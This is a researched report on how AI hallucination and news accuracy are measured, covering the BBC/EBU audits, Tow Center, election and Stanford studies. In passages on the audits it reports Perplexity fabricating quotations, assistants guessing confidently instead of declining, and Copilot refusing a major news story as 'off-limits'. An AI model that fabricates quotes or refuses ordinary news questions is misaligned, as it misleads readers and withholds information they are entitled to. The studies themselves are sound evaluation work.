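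A score that checks each claim separately can also miss a false impression that the claims create together. "The new police chief took office in March. Burglaries have since fallen by 10%" passes if both sentences are true, even if burglaries began falling the previous autumn.

### Comparing a summary with its source

When a model summarises a document, the summary can be checked against that document, so nobody has to search for evidence. Older software scored a summary by the words it shared with one written by a person. Anh-Hoang and colleagues note that such measures, of which ROUGE is the best known, fail to capture factual consistency. For example, "The council voted to close the footbridge" and "The council voted not to close the footbridge" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

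Newer tests use a model trained to judge whether a source text supports a summary of it. The software company Vectara built one such model, HHEM, and uses it to rank language models by how often their summaries are inconsistent with the source. According to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, the lowest rates in October 2025 were 0.6%, for a specialised model from AntGroup, and 0.7%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By May 2026, CodingFleet was referring to a new Vectara dataset, and rates measured on different sets of documents are not comparable.

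The rates below 1% come from summarisation, which has little in common with the task behind the rates above 50% on AA-Omniscience. A model that summarises has the facts in front of it and only needs to avoid adding to them or changing them. The low rates are encouraging for a reporter who wants a press release condensed, but they don't indicate how accurate the same model will be when asked for background from memory.

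Summary tests measure only whether the source supports the summary, so a summary passes even if it repeats a wrong date from a press release or copies the first sentence and ignores the rest. A single verdict on a summary also does not show an editor where the problem is. RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, is more useful for this because its annotators marked the exact words that lacked support.

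One legal benchmark tests for omissions and inventions together. Version 1.1 of the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, as Artificial Analysis runs it, has 120 private tasks, each with a list of criteria for the finished work. Three AI judges grade the work against every criterion, and a further check compares it with the source documents. Work that meets all the criteria but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. For a news version, an editor would have to list what a fair account of each story must include before seeing any answers. That would take far more labour than running HHEM, and editors would sometimes disagree about the list.

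### Asking the same question again

The methods so far all need a reference. Other methods need only the model, and rely on the fact that guesses tend to vary. For example, a chatbot produced three different titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, compares a text with others that the same model writes in response to the same prompt, and treats statements that don't recur as suspect.

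Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues refined the idea in 2024 with semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, so that "1962" and "It opened in 1962" count as the same answer, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the footbridge opened and gives 1962 six times, 1958 twice, and 1971 and 1949 once each. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is −Σ p ln p ≈ 1.09. Its exponential is about 3, which means the uncertainty is about the same as if three years were equally likely. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0.

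A high value is a reason to check an answer or withhold it, and the method works where there is no reference to check against, which includes much local news. However, it detects only inconsistency, and Müller and colleagues stress that it misses errors a model makes consistently. If hundreds of websites copied an early death toll, the model is likely to give that figure every time. Answers can also differ without being wrong, since a question such as "What did the minister say about the budget?" has many correct answers. The method is therefore better at catching invented dates, names and references than errors that a model picked up from its training text. It also takes several times as much computing as a single answer.

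Ordinary test scores also don't measure how consistently a model answers, because the test asks each question only once. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, and the tries are independent, it would score about 97% on an ordinary test but get the same question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Two readers who ask an assistant the same question may therefore get different answers.

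AA-Omniscience gives each model one try at each question. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that the net scores of several models barely moved over ten repetitions. This shows that the ranking is stable, but the individual answers may not be, since a model could get 60% right in every run while succeeding on a partly different set of questions each time.

### When a model does the grading

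Nearly all of these tests now use an AI grader, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of answers. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks were closer to human grading than those of three other models, including GPT-5. Some of the uncertainty comes from the marking rules. Under their instructions, the grader accepts "100.2 million" where the answer key has 100 million, and 1.75 for a man's height where the key has 1.73 metres, but counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct where the key has 28. In a news test, rules this loose could allow a wrong casualty figure to be marked correct.

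A model's score can change when the grader changes. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded the graders for its general index of model ability, and scores on the updated tests rose slightly while rankings stayed largely the same. Comparing models marked by the same grader is therefore safer than comparing new scores with last year's.

Human annotators also make mistakes. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with human verdicts on about 16,000 claims and found that they matched on 72%. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If all the matching verdicts were right, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of claims and the annotators on considerably more.

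Müller and colleagues had 193 ordinary users try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, but only 0.18 for whether sources could be verified and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Nobody checked the answers, so the ratings measure users' trust rather than how often the answers were fabricated, and a persuasive fabrication would raise them.

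Grader errors distort measured hallucination rates most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false, and a grader catches 90% of them but also rejects 1% of true claims. Among 10,000 claims, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99. The measured error rate is 1.9%, nearly double the real one, and more than half of the flagged claims are true. The same grader would be accurate enough to rank the models of 2025 on AA-Omniscience, where a third or half of all answers were wrong. When rates are near 1%, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models may come entirely from grader errors, unless people recheck the claims the grader flagged and a sample of those it passed.

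## How often do AI assistants get the news wrong?

In the largest audit in which journalists judged whole answers, 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had at least one serious fault, such as inaccuracy, poor sourcing or too little context, and 20% had serious accuracy problems. Both figures date from mid-2025, when the assistants ran on older models. Tests in 2026 have concentrated on American elections and found error rates from about 5% to 36%, depending largely on what the testers counted.

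### The BBC's first test

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. Questions such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" came from topics people had searched for on Google. The researchers preferred questions that need an explanation to those that need a single fact. Every prompt began by asking the assistant to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the block for the test.

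Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 AI-generated answers on subjects they knew, without being told which assistant had written each one. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in 91%. Of the answers that cited BBC articles, 19% introduced a factual error. In the 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, eight quotations did not match the cited article.

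Some of these errors came from old pages. Asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot relied entirely on a BBC live page from 2022 and reported that First Minister Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a campaign for a referendum, although she had since left office. Other errors contradicted a source that the assistant itself cited. Gemini wrote that the National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit. The service does recommend vaping for this purpose, as a BBC article cited elsewhere in the same answer reported.

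### Twenty-two broadcasters repeat the test

The BBC then joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, to find out whether other countries had the same problem. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters, including ZDF in Germany, Suspilne in Ukraine and NPR in the United States, across 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of the same four assistants and asked them to use its reporting where possible. Some added questions about local stories, but the headline figures cover only the 2,709 answers to core questions.

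The 271 journalists who judged the answers worked for the broadcasters and did not know which assistant they were reading. They used five criteria: accuracy (including the accuracy of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising in the broadcaster's name, and context. They rated an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and as "some issues" if it was smaller. They also rated a sourcing problem as significant if the answer gave no direct link to any source.

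Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue for evidence, and a central team then checked again. This procedure is better at removing unjustified complaints than at finding errors the first reviewer missed.

The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. Some of the percentages follow from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
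| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations (share of answers that had any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

The 45% figure is the share of answers with at least one significant issue under any of the five criteria, though people often cite it as if nearly half of what assistants write about the news were false. An answer with no links, or with links that don't support it, counts towards the 45% even if every sentence is true. For accuracy, including quotations, 20% of answers had a significant issue, and most of the statements in a flawed answer may still be correct.

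Gemini also raises the overall figure to 45%, from about 34% for the other three assistants together. It produced more than half of all the answers with significant sourcing issues, yet it had the fewest significant accuracy issues when quotations are excluded. The top row of the table is therefore not a ranking of factual accuracy.

Gemini had two main sourcing problems. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited information to a named outlet but linked to a different one or to none. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave the main factors "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none from CBC.

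### What the errors looked like

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer to the question "Who is the Pope?", although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death.

ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A check for matching figures would miss ChatGPT's omission, because both 25 and 219 appear in the source.

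Perplexity fabricated quotations in an answer to one of the BBC's additional questions, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Under the heading "Key Quotes" it gave a statement from a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else. It also reworded a real remark by a union leader, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but keeping the quotation marks.

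The assistants struggled most with fast-changing stories and contested subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant issues, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Only 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup had such issues.

AI assistants almost never declined to answer. Across core and additional questions, the broadcasters recorded 17 refusals in 3,113 attempts, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. This fits OpenAI's argument that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Some of the refusals were also failures. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits". When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini wrongly called the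 idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

The BBC and EBU also published a toolkit that sorts such errors into types for developers to monitor. Besides factual mistakes, it covers false claims about whether a source is available, wrong credit for syndicated articles, over-confident tone and answers that change with the wording of the prompt. False claims about availability can mislead people about an outlet's coverage. ChatGPT, for instance, wrongly answered that ZDF had no information about the World Cup.

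Ordinary users would struggle to find many of these faults. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because poor links made the evidence hard to trace.

### Did the assistants improve between the rounds?

The second test covered 21 more broadcasters than the first, so the drop from 51% to 45% does not measure progress. BBC/EBU therefore compared only the BBC's answers, 362 from the first test and 237 from the second.

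| Significant issues in BBC answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

With samples of this size, the fall from 51% to 37% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be. The fall in accuracy problems came mainly from Gemini, whose rate dropped from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate. Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

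Better models may not explain the whole change. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round harder for the assistants. But the second round was easier in another way, because coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, and fewer of them were about stories still developing when the assistants answered.

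### How fair was the test?

The broadcasters were judging how technology companies use their work, and they have an interest in the result because they want control over that use. The EBU (2025) and its members are pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. In the first round, many journalists reviewed answers that cited their own articles, which made them the people most likely to notice a lost nuance and to object to it.

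This objection is stronger for judgments that depend on the reviewer, such as whether an answer gives enough context, than for facts such as who was pope in May 2025. A small check in the BBC's first round found only moderate agreement between journalists who rated the same answers. In the second round, the share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would not produce so wide a range. Real differences between languages and differences in how strict reviewers were may each explain part of it. The BBC and EBU warn against using the figures to compare countries.

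A less obvious problem is that every prompt began with an instruction few people would give, such as "use NPR sources where possible". The BBC and EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster without finding anything the broadcaster had published. If so, the 72% figure overstates how often ordinary Gemini users would have met a serious sourcing issue. The instruction doesn't explain missing links as easily, and it has little to do with errors such as naming the wrong pope.

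The broadcasters also removed any technical blocks on their websites for the test. An ordinary user's assistant may be unable to read those sites and have to rely on weaker sources, which would make the test easier than normal use.

The study used free versions, which suits its aim of reproducing what most people see but makes its results a weaker guide to what subscribers see. Paying does not guarantee accuracy, however, since the BBC's 51% came mostly from paid products.

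The researchers took the questions from real searches and did not try to trap the assistants. They picked stories that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, which probably made the task easier than answering questions about local news. But one question was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which invites complaints about opinion and context however good the assistant is. Although there were 2,709 answers, they responded to only 30 questions, and the rate of significant issues varied so much between questions that another reasonable list could have moved the overall rate by several points.

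The strongest reason not to apply the 45% figure to assistants in December 2026 is that the models tested are old. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test, but OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 by the time the study appeared, and several generations have followed. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be more useful than further argument about the 2025 figures. This is difficult partly because the method needs hundreds of journalists, which makes it expensive.

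### Finding the original article

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested AI assistants on a narrower task with a definite right answer. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar described the test in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. They randomly selected ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

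ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity had the lowest failure rate of the eight tools, at 37%. Some tools invented links, and others credited a copy of an article on another site. The paid tools gave more confident wrong answers than their free counterparts. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation.

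These rates are higher than the BBC/EBU rates for accuracy because the task is different. A tool could fail to identify an excerpt and still answer a question about the same event correctly. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so in some cases the right response may have been to decline. Still, the test shows that a tool could miss an article that a conventional search engine found easily, and that it often named a different article instead of declining to answer.

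The Next Web adds that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", but supports this with a 2026 study that set a different task.

### Election questions in 2026

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok the figure was almost 52%. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, co-founded the company in 2025 and used to run news partnerships at Meta.

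Forum AI claims that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Like the BBC/EBU's 45%, this figure includes every answer with at least one of several faults. Since about 36% had a factual error, more than half of all the election answers must have failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to judge. Forum AI also found that 35% of answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT. RT is a reasonable source for what the Russian government says about the war in Ukraine, but a poor one for an account of the war itself.

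Forum AI graded these answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics, rather than with a panel of journalists. Outsiders can't easily measure that model's errors, and a company that evaluates AI gains attention from alarming results. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment for the story. Until somebody outside Forum AI checks a sample of the grades, the 36% is weaker evidence than the broadcasters' 20%, even though it concerns newer models.

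Voting information is easier to check, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a project that Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. By late October, the project had collected 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers copied their questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

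In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across questions of every kind, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, or 10.9% if misleading claims are counted too.

Error rates differed widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied about the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged roughly 7%. Three of those four belong to Google, whose Gemini had done worst in the broadcasters' audit a year earlier, so a poor result in one test does not reliably predict a poor result in the next. The published summary does not give the October sample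 size or the grading method, so the figures for individual products are less certain than the overall pattern.

For the same voting questions, 32% of attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

The share of bad answers again depends heavily on how a study defines them. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without containing anything false, so the lower October figure is not evidence that assistants improved in a month.

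According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the October test used Claude's developer interface, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, a response that does not dispute the finding.

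OpenAI and Google raised the same objection when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several assistants. OpenAI replied that a developer interface does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and Google said the test had used outdated models through an unrepresentative channel. The objection is sound in principle, since the consumer product may add a search tool or instructions that the bare model lacks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's election safeguards for Claude. But the objection does not apply to the BBC/EBU study, which used the consumer versions, and it is weaker for the October test because the nonprofit also checked the web version.

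Errors about voting also matter more as an election approaches. In a week that Anthropic analysed before its October post, 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day, and that most people who used Claude for the election wanted information, such as how to register.

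## Where in the process do news answers go wrong?

Most wrong answers about the news seem to result from a failed search. In a Stanford University study of six AI models, more than 70% of errors occurred because the model had not found the right source, and only about 3% because it had misread one. Journalists audit finished answers, so they can rarely tell whether the search or the writing caused an error.

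In *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou summarise their team's study of AI answers to news questions. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the team collected same-day articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, or 2,100 over the two weeks. Six models with web search answered every question, giving 12,600 answers. The questions were about details such as an exact figure, a time or a place. One question was why NASA had cut short a launch rehearsal for its Artemis II mission, and the correct answer was a hydrogen leak.

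| Model | Correct, all services | Correct, US & Canada | Correct, Hindi | Answers linking to BBC News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 0.0% |
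| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% | |

At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash makes an error about once every 22 questions and GPT-5 about once every 7. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers estimate that any advantage was at most about one percentage point, but Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 is smaller than that.

The five answer options made the test much easier. On 6 April the models answered one day's questions both with and without the options, and their accuracy was 87% with them and about 70–71% without. Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference, because a model that could answer 71% of the questions and picked options at random for the rest would score about 77%. The options must also have helped in other ways, perhaps by letting models rule out wrong answers or search for something specific. The ranking of the models stayed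 the same.

When questions had no answer options, the AI graders marked "I could not find this" as wrong. The 29–30% failure rate therefore includes honest admissions of not finding an answer as well as false statements.

### Eight kinds of error

Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from the main test into eight classes.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
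| Retrieval failure: the model found too little relevant material | 38.8% | Gemini 3 Pro could not find when a Canadian councillor learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. It estimated 15:30 from the length of the lockdown, but he heard after 17:00. |
| Source divergence: the model used a related source with different details | 32.7% | GPT-5 said that 10% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article said 7%. |
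| Answer formatting: the information was right but the submitted answer was not | 9.2% | GPT-5 explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, and then submitted option A. |
| Inference override: the model replaced evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% | An article gave the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, and a model substituted the standard figure of 4,096 km. |
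| Entity misbinding: the model attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place | 4.5% | In the BBC/EBU audit, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers. |
| Reading comprehension: the model misread the right source | 3.3% | Claude gave a television budget as C$3.6 million, apparently mistaking US dollars for Canadian. The article said less than C$5 million. |
| Temporal misalignment: the model confused dates or used old information | 1.8% | Asked in 2025 who had won Portugal's elections, Copilot described those of 2024, also in the BBC/EBU audit. |
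| Qualifier binding: the model dropped or misapplied a condition | 1.5% | A model describes a proposed law as enacted. |

The shares are approximate because all three AI judges agreed on the class of only 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each judge chose a different class, and a fixed order of priority decided which one was used. The Stanford team did not publish a class for every example, so the school shooting and television budget examples are in the rows whose definitions they fit best.

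The weakest models made most of the errors, with GPT-4o mini responsible for about 43% and GPT-5 for another 21%. Better models can make different kinds of errors. Inference override accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with less than 10% for every other model.

What looks like a failure of the search engine can be the result of a bad query from the model, which writes the searches, chooses which pages to open and decides when to stop looking. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested systems on news questions that require a short written answer and details from several articles. In its standard set-up, every model has the same search engine and may make up to five searches and open up to five pages. Across all the systems and settings tested, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and how much searching it could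 do.

### How an answer can match its source and still be wrong

In the question about merchant sailors, GPT-5 took its answer of 10% from a shipping industry website, and English-language maritime sources commonly put the share at 10–12%. The answer counted as wrong because the question came from an article that reported 7%. It was not a hallucination in the sense of a statement its source does not support, and it may be true for another year or another definition of a sailor.

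The researchers found three ways this happens. A model may use a source in another language, as GPT-5 did here. It may find the right subject at the wrong scope, such as a country's crude oil imports when the question is about all its imports. Or, if it can't find what somebody said, it may answer from general knowledge of the subject.

Errors that come from a cited page are harder to catch than fabrications, because a reader who follows the link will find that the page agrees with the answer. They are a particular risk when figures change quickly. When asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods, GPT-5 answered about 50,000 and cited two reports with that figure. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. The lower number may have been right earlier in the evacuation.

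Some of these "errors" are disagreements between sources. The BBC reported that US tariff revenue had reached $240 billion in the previous year. Gemini 3 Pro found estimates from $240 billion to more than $320 billion and chose $320 billion. A good news answer would have explained that the estimates differed, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for that.

The answer key could also be doubtful. It put the audience for the Super Bowl half-time show at 125 million, the figure the BBC had reported. But sources that Gemini 3 Pro found gave about that number as the average audience for the game, and one figure based on Nielsen ratings put the half-time audience at 128.2 million. The model picked 135 million, which didn't match the ratings figure either.

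### What search and links contributed

The researchers switched off search for the US & Canada questions to measure how much the models depended on it. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, with the other models in between. Grok 4 went from less than one wrong answer in 25 a day to about twelve.

Even without search, the models answered 51–61% of the questions correctly, although the news was more recent than their training data. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Some questions asked for established facts that had come up in new stories, such as which department houses India's intelligence service. Lucky guesses also helped, so the share of questions that required a search was probably higher than the drop in accuracy without search.

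How often a model linked to sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers had told the models to cite their sources, and the share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked third. The rank correlation between linking and accuracy was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

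Few answers linked to the BBC, even though every question came from a BBC article. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work without permission. Stanford HAI suggests that Grok 4 may have linked to the BBC more often because it crawls more aggressively, not because it searches better. The models could usually find the same facts elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with a quarter as many BBC links, and Claude got 90% right with none.

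### Why Hindi did worst

Every model scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere.

The models seem to have understood the Hindi questions but had trouble finding the relevant articles. With search switched off, GPT-5 answered nearly 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, about the same share as the models managed in English. Search then added only 15 points in Hindi, about half as much as in English.

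The services often found English pages for Hindi questions. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for these questions, with 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, a Hindi news channel. Across all six services, nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English.

But reliance on English sources can't be the whole explanation, because answers to Russian questions also relied on them, and accuracy in Russian was still 89.9%. English Wikipedia and the Guardian together supplied 5.4% of citations for those questions, while RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet, supplied 2.2%. These shares are too small to show much about what language most of the citations were in.

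The researchers name several other possible causes. BBC Hindi publishes more stories about local events, transport and education, which the models handled less well in every language. This explains only part of the gap, because some of it remained when the team compared stories on the same topic. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location, so somebody searching from Delhi might get more Hindi pages. For some events, there may also be more coverage in English. Outsiders can't separate these causes without access to the companies' search systems.

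A later study of mental health questions suggests that the difference in sourcing between languages depends a lot on the product. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared answers to the same three questions in seven languages and found an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the others. Google's AI Overview gave no sources for 30% of Hindi answers, while Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

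The same study shows how the counting method can exaggerate a language gap. For Twi, a language of Ghana, only 2.5% of citations counted as language-appropriate when the researchers looked at national web domains. The share rose to 37.6% when they included Twi pages on foreign sites. The Stanford team assigned each website one main language, so it may have missed some Hindi pages on mainly English sites.

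### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news, so the Stanford team also tested questions with a mistake in them. Over four days, it changed one detail, such as a name or a date, in questions from the US & Canada service and gave 100 of these questions to each of four models. In one question, the team said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, when it was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention the mistake.

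The models had answered 88–96% of the ordinary questions correctly. On the altered ones they did much worse.

| Model | Flagged or corrected the false premise | Chose the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 scored close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. Grok 4 often found the right facts without pointing out the mistake. Claude was much better at spotting mistakes but often chose the wrong option anyway. With 100 questions per model, the difference between Claude's 46% and Gemini's 55% could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Grok 4 is too large to be chance.

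The multiple-choice format may explain part of the mismatch between the two columns. In the Jackson question, the right answer was "None of the above", but the options also included the father's real birth name. A model that corrected the false premise and then chose that name would lose the point, although most readers would find its answer helpful. For news readers, how often a model accepts the false premise without comment probably matters more. GPT-5 did so 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%.

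The practical effect depends on how often people ask questions that contain this kind of mistake, which the study did not measure. If one question in twenty did, GPT-5's overall accuracy would fall from 88% to about 85%. The researchers treat the results as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday performance.

Newer assistants did better in a test on foreign propaganda by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. The test had 30 questions, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled,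 and every chatbot caught the error.

This does not show that the problem has gone away. Propaganda that spreads widely attracts journalists and fact-checkers, so a search is likely to find a rebuttal, but nobody will have published one for a mistake that a single user has just made. Published corrections don't always help either. In August 2026, Full Fact found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims online, before and after it had written about them.

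### How 95% accuracy fits with faults in 45% of answers

The best models in the Stanford test were right about 95% of the time, while journalists in the BBC/EBU audit found significant faults in 45% of answers. Most of this gap exists because the two tests counted different things as failures.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI, with answer options | Choosing the wrong option | 12% |
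| Stanford HAI, without options | A wrong answer or no answer | 29–30% |
| BBC/EBU, accuracy only | A significant factual error or misquotation anywhere in the answer | 20% |
| BBC/EBU, all criteria | Any significant fault, including poor sourcing or missing context | 45% |

Without answer options, the Stanford failure rate is higher than the broadcasters' rate of accuracy problems, probably because the Stanford questions asked for details that might appear in only a few articles, while the broadcasters chose widely covered stories. The broadcasters' 45% figure also includes problems that a multiple-choice test can't detect, such as a missing link or an opinion presented as fact.

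Other differences have the opposite effect on the results. The Stanford questions gave the date and described the event precisely, whereas the broadcasters used short questions like those people type into a search engine. A multiple-choice answer also needs only one correct detail, while each extra detail in a written answer could be wrong.

The studies also tested different models. The broadcasters tested free consumer products in mid-2025, while the Stanford team used mostly newer models through developer interfaces. The studies did not use a common set of questions, so nobody can say how much of the difference between 45% and 12% comes from better models, and it would be wrong to treat the lower figure as progress.

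### Newer models

All six models in the Stanford test are now out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test began, and xAI had published instructions for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The figures for individual models are therefore mainly of historical interest. The finding that search causes most errors may last longer, because even a better model can't report an article it doesn't find. However, newer models may also search better.

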